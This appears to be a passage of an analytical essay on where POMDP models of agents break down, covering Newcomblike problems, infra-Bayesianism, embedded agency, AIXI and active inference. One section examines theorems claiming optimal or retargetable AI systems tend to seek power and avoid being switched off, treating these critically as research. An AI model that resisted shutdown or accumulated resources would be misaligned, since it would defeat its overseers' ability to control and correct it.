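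If the agent acted differently, the contents of the box would stay the same in the POMDP, while in the MDP they vary with the action. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about the same point. Causal theorists recommend taking both boxes because nothing the agent does now can change what is in them. Evidential theorists recommend taking only one because doing so is strong evidence that it is full. The modeller adopts one of these views by choosing a tuple, so the planner's output is not evidence for either theory.

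#### Learning against a predictor

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP whose transitions and rewards can also depend on the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5, and the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the policy's probability of taking only the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The policy earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy always takes only the opaque box and earns 10.

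A Q-learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, whatever p is. It therefore takes both more often, which lowers p, and the learner ends up earning 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a learner's value estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the actions with the highest values, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all best given how the environment responds to that policy. Taking one box, the best policy in Newcomb's problem, is not ratifiable, although the absent-minded driver's best plan passes a similar test. A learner can still settle on one box if it stops exploring, because it no longer finds out what taking both would earn.

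Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes its highest-valued action never does this, so its policy cannot converge. Learners that reduce their randomness slowly did converge in tests on a version with unequal rewards, but Bell and colleagues construct another problem in which such learners almost surely do not converge.

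The assumption can also fail in ordinary settings. Suppose a company tests self-driving cars by choosing a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using, and the test may favour careful driving. Once the company makes all its cars careful and other drivers know it, those drivers may cut in front of the cars more often, and the test results would no longer apply.

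#### Ranking policies instead of actions

One remedy is to calculate a value for each whole policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does this. In their version of the problem, the boxes can contain 1 and 10, and a predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy. A policy that takes one box with probability p earns

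10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p,

which rises with p when α is above 0.55. Their agent took one box above this accuracy and both below it. However, it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. It succeeded because it compared policies, and an ordinary expected-value calculation over policies would have given the same result.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments. Oesterheld (2019) considers agents that seek a high score from an overseer. Such an agent's behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as the agent's own, because the overseer has to calculate how good each action was.

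These richer models can represent an environment that responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions, but they do not settle the philosophical dispute. A causal decision theorist can agree that taking one box is the best policy to have and still hold that an agent standing in front of the boxes should take both. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice has the same form.

### When the true world is not on the list

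Suppose the sensor in the tiger problem breaks, so that each sound is equally likely to come from the left or the right, wherever the tiger is. The agent still believes the sensor is 85% accurate. It listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer sounds.

| | Sensor is 85% accurate | Sensor is pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sounds before opening a door | 2.7 | 4 |
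| Agent's confidence when it opens the door | 97% | 97% |
| How often it is right | 97% | 50% |
| Average reward for opening the door | 6.7 | −45 |

The noise delays the agent slightly but doesn't make it less confident. Seeing its rewards would not reduce its confidence either, because its model allows for only one accuracy. The agent would treat each loss as one of the 3% of cases in which a lead of two is misleading.

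The modeller can make the sensor's accuracy a hidden constant and include "pure noise" among its possible values. The agent can then learn about the accuracy by checking whether pairs of sounds match while the tiger stays put. The two sounds match 74.5% of the time if the sensor is 85% accurate and 50% of the time if it is noise. If half of the first 50 pairs match, the odds that the sensor is noise, rather than 85% accurate, rise by a factor of almost 1,000.

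This remedy works only if the list contains the truth. If the agent considers only accuracies of 85% and 95%, and always hears at least two sounds before opening a door, it becomes nearly certain that the accuracy is 85%. That figure is less wrong than 95%, but the agent still loses 45 on average each time it opens a door.

#### What Bayes' rule still guarantees

The realizability assumption fails here. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that a Bayesian agent still has a bound on its prediction score without it. Each prediction's score is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so lower scores are better. Over any run, the agent's total score exceeds that of a hypothesis h by at most −log₂ π(h), where π(h) is the prior probability of h. This holds because the agent gives the whole sequence at least π(h) times the probability that h gives it. For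 example, an agent with a prior of 1/8 for h can never score more than 3 bits worse than h, even if every hypothesis it considers is false.

The guarantee covers only how the agent's predictions compare with those of the hypotheses on the list. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability the agent's probabilities may oscillate forever or be badly calibrated. Its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may also be wrong.

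A tiger that never moves can illustrate the oscillation. If the sensor is noise, one side's lead in sounds heard wanders like the score in a coin-tossing game. After 100 sounds a lead of ten is not unusual, and the agent then assigns odds of about 34 million to one to a conclusion that is wrong half the time. Because the lead will keep switching sides, the agent swings between near certainty of "left" and near certainty of "right", even though its filter applies Bayes' rule correctly.

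#### Judging plans by their worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that cannot include the true world among their hypotheses. It separates uncertainty that the agent can express in probabilities from *Knightian* uncertainty, where the agent has no basis for choosing probabilities. To handle Knightian uncertainty, the agent keeps a set of environments and ranks each policy by its lowest expected return across the set.

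A set can describe the world incompletely. Aryal and colleagues give the example of two slot machines whose chances of paying may change at every step, even adversarially. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Their agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The agent doesn't need a theory of how the probabilities change, so its assumptions can be true of a world too complicated for it to model. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice.

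The agent needs a special update rule to keep its plans consistent. Suppose that if a fair coin lands tails, the agent receives 0 in environment 1 or 10 in environment 2. If the coin lands heads, the agent chooses between X, which pays 4 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, and Y, which pays 2 in both.

| When the agent compares plans | Plan | Expected payment in environment 1 | Expected payment in environment 2 | Worst case |
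|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | X | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Before the toss | Y | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| After heads, ignoring tails | X | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After heads, ignoring tails | Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that ignored the payment it had missed would plan to choose X and then switch to Y. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by adding to each environment an offset equal to the expected return from the branches the observation ruled out. After heads, the offsets are 0 and 5, so the agent ranks the plans as it did before the toss. Its choice depends on a payment it can no longer receive, which violates Gustafsson's separability premise. For a Bayesian with a single probability distribution, the offset is the same for every plan, so it has no effect.

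Worst-case reasoning can be extremely cautious. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem treats every sensor accuracy from 50% to 85% as possible, with no probabilities attached. At 50%, the sensor is pure noise, and any policy that might open a door does worse than listening forever. Such a sensor can produce any sequence of sounds, so the agent never opens a door, whatever it hears, even if the sensor is in fact 85% accurate.

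Aryal and colleagues measured this trade-off with two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Their agent used ordinary probabilities for which machine was better and Knightian uncertainty for whether the world was risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

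| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution increases returns when most worlds are risky but the Bayesian expects them to be safe. It makes no difference when the Bayesian already expects risky worlds, and it reduces returns when nearly all worlds are safe. Even the misinformed Bayesian gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, so the experiment shows the harm of a bad prior, not of leaving out the true hypothesis. The implementation covers only problems whose state doesn't change, so it cannot yet replace a POMDP planner.

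### When the agent is part of the world

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the third assumption with two characters. A POMDP describes the first, Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no sharply defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, is made of the same kind of parts as it is, and can reason about and modify herself.

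In a POMDP, the environment's state also stays fixed while the agent updates its belief and plans. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* removes this assumption. It defines V(l, M, E) as the utility of the history that results when machine M runs program l in environment E, so a program can lose value by reacting too late. This accounts for thinking time, but the machine is still separate from the environment.

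Reasoning about oneself causes a different difficulty. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent can prove "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

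1. If P has a proof, an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the 10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P.

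The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. A POMDP agent avoids this problem because the modeller supplies T and R, which give the results of every action, including those the agent will never take. An agent inside the world has to work out for itself what would happen if it took an action that it can prove it won't take.

#### The limits of AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) is the most general agent of Alexei's kind. It considers every computable environment, gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class that the first one considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. Demski and Garrabrant add that AIXI still predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, but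 that the known optimality results for its actions assume realizability.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a direct repair called joint AIXI, which treats its own actions and its observations as the output of a single process. In a very simple environment, where the agent receives only a reward equal to its last action, joint AIXI never settles on the correct prediction for some sequences of actions. Its probabilities can add up to less than 1, and a version that rescales them to add up to 1 does learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions occur. The proofs of both results let an adversary choose the actions, so it remains unknown whether joint AIXI would fail if it chose its own actions.

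Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI. It uses machines that can consult an oracle about how other machines with the same oracle behave. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The agent can then include worlds that contain agents like itself among its hypotheses, which restores realizability. But the agent still needs unlimited computing power, so reflective AIXI does not describe an agent smaller than its world.

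#### Big worlds

Javed and Sutton's (2024) "big world" hypothesis is that the world is much larger than any agent, so an agent should keep adapting instead of looking for one final solution. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version in which the environment's own dynamics run the agent.

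One example from Lewandowski and colleagues is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid where each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its eight neighbours. The next state of a block of 10 by 10 cells depends only on the block and the 44 cells around it. If those 44 cells are the block's inputs, we can treat the block as an agent and the rest of the grid as its environment. They prove that, under a condition of this kind, an embedded agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states.

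This is a partial defence of the POMDP, because the model can still apply to an agent that is part of the world. But the condition requires that only the agent's inputs can affect its internal state, and heat or a power cut can change a real computer's memory. A modeller can restore the condition by counting everything that affects the memory as an observation, but would then have to count even a hammer blow as one.

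Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent becomes suboptimal if it stops learning. This result depends on the goal they give the agent, which is to behave in complex ways that it can still learn to predict from its past, so it does not show that every goal in a big world requires endless learning. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm in a very large world without learning anything.

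#### Where the agent ends

Where the modeller draws the boundary can also change whether an agent counts as optimal. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) points out that optimal value functions depend on this choice. Suppose a robot chooses between a button that gives a reward of 1 and a button that gives 0, and a random number generator in its circuits switches its choice 10% of the time. If the generator is part of the environment, the best possible average reward is 0.9, and a robot that always selects the first button is optimal. If the generator is part of the agent, the best possible average is 1, and the same robot is not optimal.

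*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to agency itself. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer can judge each of these properties only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices such as which variables to include in a causal model. For example, a fixed policy adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires responding differently to the same input.

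Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer no formal proof. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, a stronger claim than their examples support. An observer has to choose a boundary, but the system's dynamics determine whether that boundary meets a condition like the one in Lewandowski and colleagues' theorem. Abel and colleagues also suggest that one could compare frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which would make some choices better than others.

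### How far idealization excuses the model

Defenders of the POMDP can reply that every model is an idealization. Demski and Garrabrant accept much of this. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies an unrunnable algorithm because it helps explain algorithms that people do run. So AIXI's need for infinite computing power is not an objection to it.

The reply works when a small departure from the assumption causes only a small loss. If the sensor in the tiger problem is 80% accurate instead of 85%, an agent that waits for a lead of two still earns about 3.5 on average when it opens a door. If Newcomb's predictor is right 51% of the time, the one-box policy averages $510,000 and the two-box policy $491,000. Ignoring the predictor therefore loses less than 4%, but it would lose about 99% if the predictor were right 99% of the time.

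Demski and Garrabrant argue that embedded agents also face problems that better approximations to AIXI would not solve. The five-and-ten problem supports this claim, because its agent takes the $10 if it stops searching early and the $5 if it searches long enough, so extra computing power makes its choice worse.

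## Judging an argument that takes the model as a premise

An idealization that is harmless in an engineer's model can still undermine a proof about rational agents. In a 2021 discussion of the essay *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments*, one commenter was willing to describe agents as POMDPs, but would object if the model were "a central assumption needed to prove a significant claim about rational agents".

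### The objection to a single clock

The commenter objected to how a POMDP treats time. A POMDP describes the world as a sequence of states, each covering the whole world at one moment. According to the theory of relativity, distant places share no such moment. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two events came first if light could not travel from either event to the other. The commenter inferred that designing agents to think in states restricts them needlessly, and that capable agents won't all come to think that way. As an extreme case, the commenter imagined someone using POMDP agents to argue that accepting relativity is irrational. The objection does not count against giving agents internal state.

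A second commenter replied that how agents think need not depend on fundamental physics. Agents mostly face human-scale problems, the commenter argued, and will think in whatever way helps with those. If they think in states, a model of their goals should use states too. A third added that no realistic agent can store a detailed state of the world, and that this limit matters more than relativity.

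The second commenter is right that physics does not determine how a particular agent thinks. But a proof about every rational agent cannot rely on what is usually true at a human scale, so this reply does not adequately defend an argument that needs the clock.

Fewer arguments need a clock shared by all observers than the objection suggests. All observers agree on the order of a small agent's own observations and actions, so its history, internal state and update rule don't depend on whose clock is used. The modeller can define the hidden states using any one observer's clock. Another observer's clock would give different hidden states but the same probabilities for what the agent observes, so a predictive state would not change.

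The clock matters more for goals about the hidden state. The second commenter proposed that a utilitarian's reward at each step could be the total happiness in the world at that step. The choice of clock then makes a difference only if later happiness is discounted, because otherwise each bit of happiness counts once on any clock. Suppose two colonies ten light-years apart hold festivals at the same time, according to the colonists. A traveller passing the first colony at half the speed of light, heading for the second, would date the second festival almost six years before the first. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the colonists weight the festivals equally, but the traveller gives the second about a third more weight.

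The first commenter suggested a definition of utility that does not depend on a clock. Utility is the sum of the scores given to the contents of a small window at each position in space and time. A window one time step long gives ordinary rewards, and a window the size of a person gives a form of utilitarianism. An argument that needs only a sum of local values can use this definition instead.

A single clock is also a poor assumption for some ordinary systems. If an agent runs on computers in several cities, messages between them take time, so its parts may not all act on the same internal state. A theorem about the agent's internal state might then apply to each computer but not to the whole system.

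### A procedure for checking

The first commenter's test requires us to find out what a proof relies on. Five questions help with this.

1. What kind of claim is the conclusion? It may be that an agent can be described in a certain way, that one can build an optimal agent that way, that a competent agent must be that way, or that a rational agent ought to be.
2. Which features of the model does the proof use? Common ones are visible states, a correct model, summed rewards, exact optimality, perfect recall and a fixed boundary between agent and environment.
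3. Does the conclusion survive when we weaken each feature? Showing that it does takes a new proof, and showing that it doesn't takes a counterexample.
4. Does a feature already decide the disputed question? Summed rewards decide the dispute about separability in this way, and a fixed starting distribution does the same in Newcomb's problem.
5. Does the conclusion exclude any behaviour? The claim that an agent maximises some utility over histories does not.

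The answers lead to one of four verdicts on each feature.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | the model makes a claim easier to understand, but the argument doesn't depend on it | the tiger problem, used to explain why information has value |
| Sufficient condition | the conclusion holds for agents with this feature, and the proof is silent about others | a correct model, in the theorem that a belief state is enough for optimal action |
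| Removable premise | a weaker assumption leads to the same conclusion | exact optimality, in arguments that a competent agent needs a predictive memory |
| Unjustified premise | the argument needs the feature, and nobody has shown that the agents in question have it | summed rewards, in an argument that rational agents ignore refused options |

An unjustified premise does not make the conclusion false. It means that the argument gives us no reason to believe it.

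The second commenter also warned against preferring a theory because it is formal, and gave the example of behaviourism, which was more formal than everyday psychology but less correct. Formal arguments do have an advantage, because we can list their premises and test them one at a time.

### Whether optimal policies seek power

Many arguments about the dangers of AI include the claim that capable systems with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gain resources. Turner and colleagues formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

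Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left, which switches it off for good, or turn right and settle in any of three rooms. Only the ending matters, and the four endings have four different values. These values can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways, and "off" is the best in 6 of them. An optimal robot therefore turns right in the other 18.

The theorem extends this count to finite MDPs. It compares two sets of courses the agent could follow, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states renamed. For any reward function, if we rearrange its values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the results favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

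Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average return an optimal agent could get from there, taken over many possible reward functions. They leave out the reward of the state itself and rescale the result. If the values of the endings are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the discount is close to 1, a state that gives access to n endings has a power of n/(n + 1). In the example, this is 3/4 after a right turn and 1/2 after a left turn.

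Turner and colleagues show that seeking power is not the same as acting optimally. In one of their examples, going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going north-east to a power of 2/3, yet north is not more likely to be optimal. One reason is that gaining power can require a detour. Suppose one road leads directly to a town with three possible endings, and another reaches the town through a crossing that has one extra ending of its own. The crossing has more power because it gives access to all four endings. But three times in four the best ending is in the town, which the direct road reaches a step sooner. If the states along the way also have random rewards, going to the crossing first is optimal only 40% of the time.

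#### Replacing optimality

Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the conclusion does not depend on exact optimality, which no real system achieves. They consider any decision rule with adjustable parameters, such as the values of the endings. Roughly, the rule is retargetable from option A to option B if, whenever a setting of the parameters makes it favour A, some rearrangement of that setting makes it favour B. If each setting that favours A has n such rearrangements, and no two settings share any, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

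If the robot chooses "off" at the junction, swapping the value of "off" with that of any of the three rooms sends it to that room instead. This gives the three-to-one ratio without assuming that the robot picks the best ending. For example, a robot that always picks the worst ending also switches itself off in 6 of the 24 cases. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any decision-making that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable.

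The argument can therefore drop the premise of exact optimality, but it still requires retargetability. A robot that turns left whatever the values are is not retargetable. To apply the theorem to a trained system, one would have to show that changing the training goal changes which outcomes the system brings about.

#### Counting goals and counting states

The count gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers do not choose goals that way. They reward a football program for scoring and a robot hand for solving a puzzle, and most rearrangements of such rewards would be complicated and pointless. If designers nearly always rewarded switching off on request, the robot at the junction would usually turn left, and the theorem would still be true. The theorem describes the set of possible goals, so using it to predict what real systems will do requires a further premise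 about which goals they have.

The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the robot distinguishes four ways of being off but only three rooms, an optimal robot switches itself off in 4 of 7 cases. In the extreme case, the state records the whole history. Suppose the model lasts ten steps, allows two actions at every step, and keeps recording them even after the robot is off. Each first action then leaves 2⁹ = 512 possible histories, so neither has an advantage.

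*MDPs are not subjective* replies to this objection that the modeller is not free to choose the MDP, because the way the agent is built and the dynamics of its task determine it. In Pac-Man, for example, the modeller cannot declare that one losing screen is a million different states if the agent receives the same input for all of them.

This answers the charge that the result is arbitrary, but it also narrows the claim. Anyone who applies the theorem to a system has to find out how that system represents outcomes. *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* argues that there may not always be a clear answer, because a network can predict values well without sorting situations into more and less similar states. The essay presents this as a small and disputable argument against using finite MDPs by default.

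The theorem's prediction is also easy to misread, because an agent can tend to avoid one particular ending without keeping its options open at every step. Suppose a car enters a one-way street with ten parking spaces that have random values. Each time it drives on, it loses an option, so staying put preserves the most power. But the first space is the best only one time in ten, so an optimal driver usually drives past it and starts giving up options immediately. The car still ends up somewhere other than the last space nine times in ten.

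#### Adding hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the state. Suppose the three rooms look identical, so the robot cannot choose between them and ends up in each with equal probability. If the four endings have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, turning right is worth the average of the three rooms. Switching off is better whenever its value is 3 or 4, which happens in 12 of the 24 ways to assign the values, so the tendency to stay on disappears. If signs on the doors let the robot tell the rooms apart, the ratio would return to three to one in favour of staying on.

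The proof about retargetable agents can cover hidden states, because it concerns the outcomes an agent can bring about and doesn't require the agent to see everything. But its counting condition must then apply to the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can produce given what it observes. The three rooms no longer count as three options if the robot can reach them only by chance. The assumption of full observability can therefore be dropped in some environments but not in others.

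A single agent could have any of the 24 assignments, so the theorem rules out only claims about the whole set, such as the claim that most assignments make switching off optimal. As one commenter on *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* points out, although all coherent behaviour fits a utility function, it does not follow that most of it seeks power.

### Active inference as a general account of action

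Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. *Active Inference: A Process Theory* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) describes the version for discrete states, in which the agent's model of the world is a POMDP without rewards. In place of rewards, the model has a distribution C over observations, which assigns higher probability to those the agent prefers.

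The agent keeps an approximate belief q about the hidden state s. After an observation o, it adjusts q to minimise the variational free energy

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o),

where KL measures how far q is from the correct Bayesian belief. The second term doesn't depend on q, so F is lowest when q is the belief that a Bayes filter would compute. To choose a plan π, the agent estimates the expected free energy

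G(π) = −(expected information about hidden states) − E[log C(o) | π],

and it favours plans with a low G. It thus looks for preferred observations and for information. Friston and colleagues offer this as a general account of action, and they argue that any system that maintains itself in a changing environment can be described as minimising free energy.

The theory makes several kinds of claim, which need separate assessment.

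#### Building agents and choosing a norm

The construction claim has some support. In *Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference* (2023), Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues find that, when the state is visible, the standard active inference scheme can maximise reward one step ahead but not in general over longer plans, while a recursive version can do so over any finite horizon. The agent that Heins and colleagues built in *AXIOM* (2025) learned simple video games within 10,000 steps of play, but it also has built-in assumptions about objects and how they interact, so its success doesn't show that minimising free energy was decisive.

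As a norm, active inference differs from maximising expected reward because it values information for its own sake. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem can either listen or glance at a television that shows which of two equally likely channels is on. Both actions carry the same small penalty, and the channel never affects anything the agent cares about. At p = 0.5, a sound provides about 0.27 nats of information about the tiger (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the television provides 0.69 nats about the channel. An agent that compares expected free energy one step ahead will glance at the television. A planner that maximises reward values the sound only for the better decisions it allows, and gives no value to learning the channel.

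A defender who claims that curiosity is rational needs a separate argument for it. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021) show in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the information term does not follow directly from minimising free energy in the future. They extend F to future observations in the way they consider natural, and the result discourages exploration. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), De Vries and colleagues in effect reply by recovering G from a variational free energy, after adding to the agent's model both preferences and a prior that favours information. This unifies the mathematics, but the added prior already contains the preference for information, so it cannot also justify that preference.

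#### The "as if" defence

Defenders often say that a system only behaves *as if* it minimised free energy. It need not calculate F or contain a POMDP, just as a falling stone need not solve equations. Friston has compared the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which is a method for deriving models rather than a hypothesis to test. Andrews (2021), in *The Math is Not the Territory*, likewise holds that the mathematics has no empirical content until someone uses it to model a particular system.

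This defence protects the descriptive claim by giving up much of its content. Many versions of the theory make the probability of each plan π proportional to E(π) × exp(−G(π)), where E(π) is a habit term. An observer who may choose E freely can fit any behaviour by assigning all the probability to whatever the agent did. The theory becomes testable when a researcher fixes the preferences, habits and hidden states in advance, for example by fitting them to one set of a person's choices and using them to predict another. The evidence then concerns that particular model.

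The defence also does not support the stronger claims. Even if every persisting system behaves as if it minimised free energy, that gives us no reason to think that a competent agent has a POMDP inside it or that a rational agent ought to reason with one.

#### Where the boundary comes from

The argument that self-maintaining systems minimise free energy relies on a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the blanket's values, the inside and outside provide no further information about each other. For an agent, the blanket is supposed to consist of its sensors and its means of acting.

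Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a property of a statistical model that helps the modeller with calculations. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. They object that supporters move from the first to the second without the extra assumptions this step needs. Using a model to infer something about a system does not show that the system itself makes inferences.

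In the POMDP of the corridor robot, sensor readings and commands separate the robot's memory from its position because the modeller allowed no other connection between them. The Markov blanket in the model is therefore not evidence that a real robot has such a boundary, and an embedded agent of the kind Demski and Garrabrant describe may not have one.

*How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) examines how often the required conditions hold in simple linear systems, where the answer can be calculated. It finds that they hold only for a narrow range of parameters. The systems that meet them also lack the asymmetry between perception and action that is typical of living things. The blanket is therefore an unjustified premise in an argument about all agents, though a researcher can still test whether a particular system meets the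 conditions.
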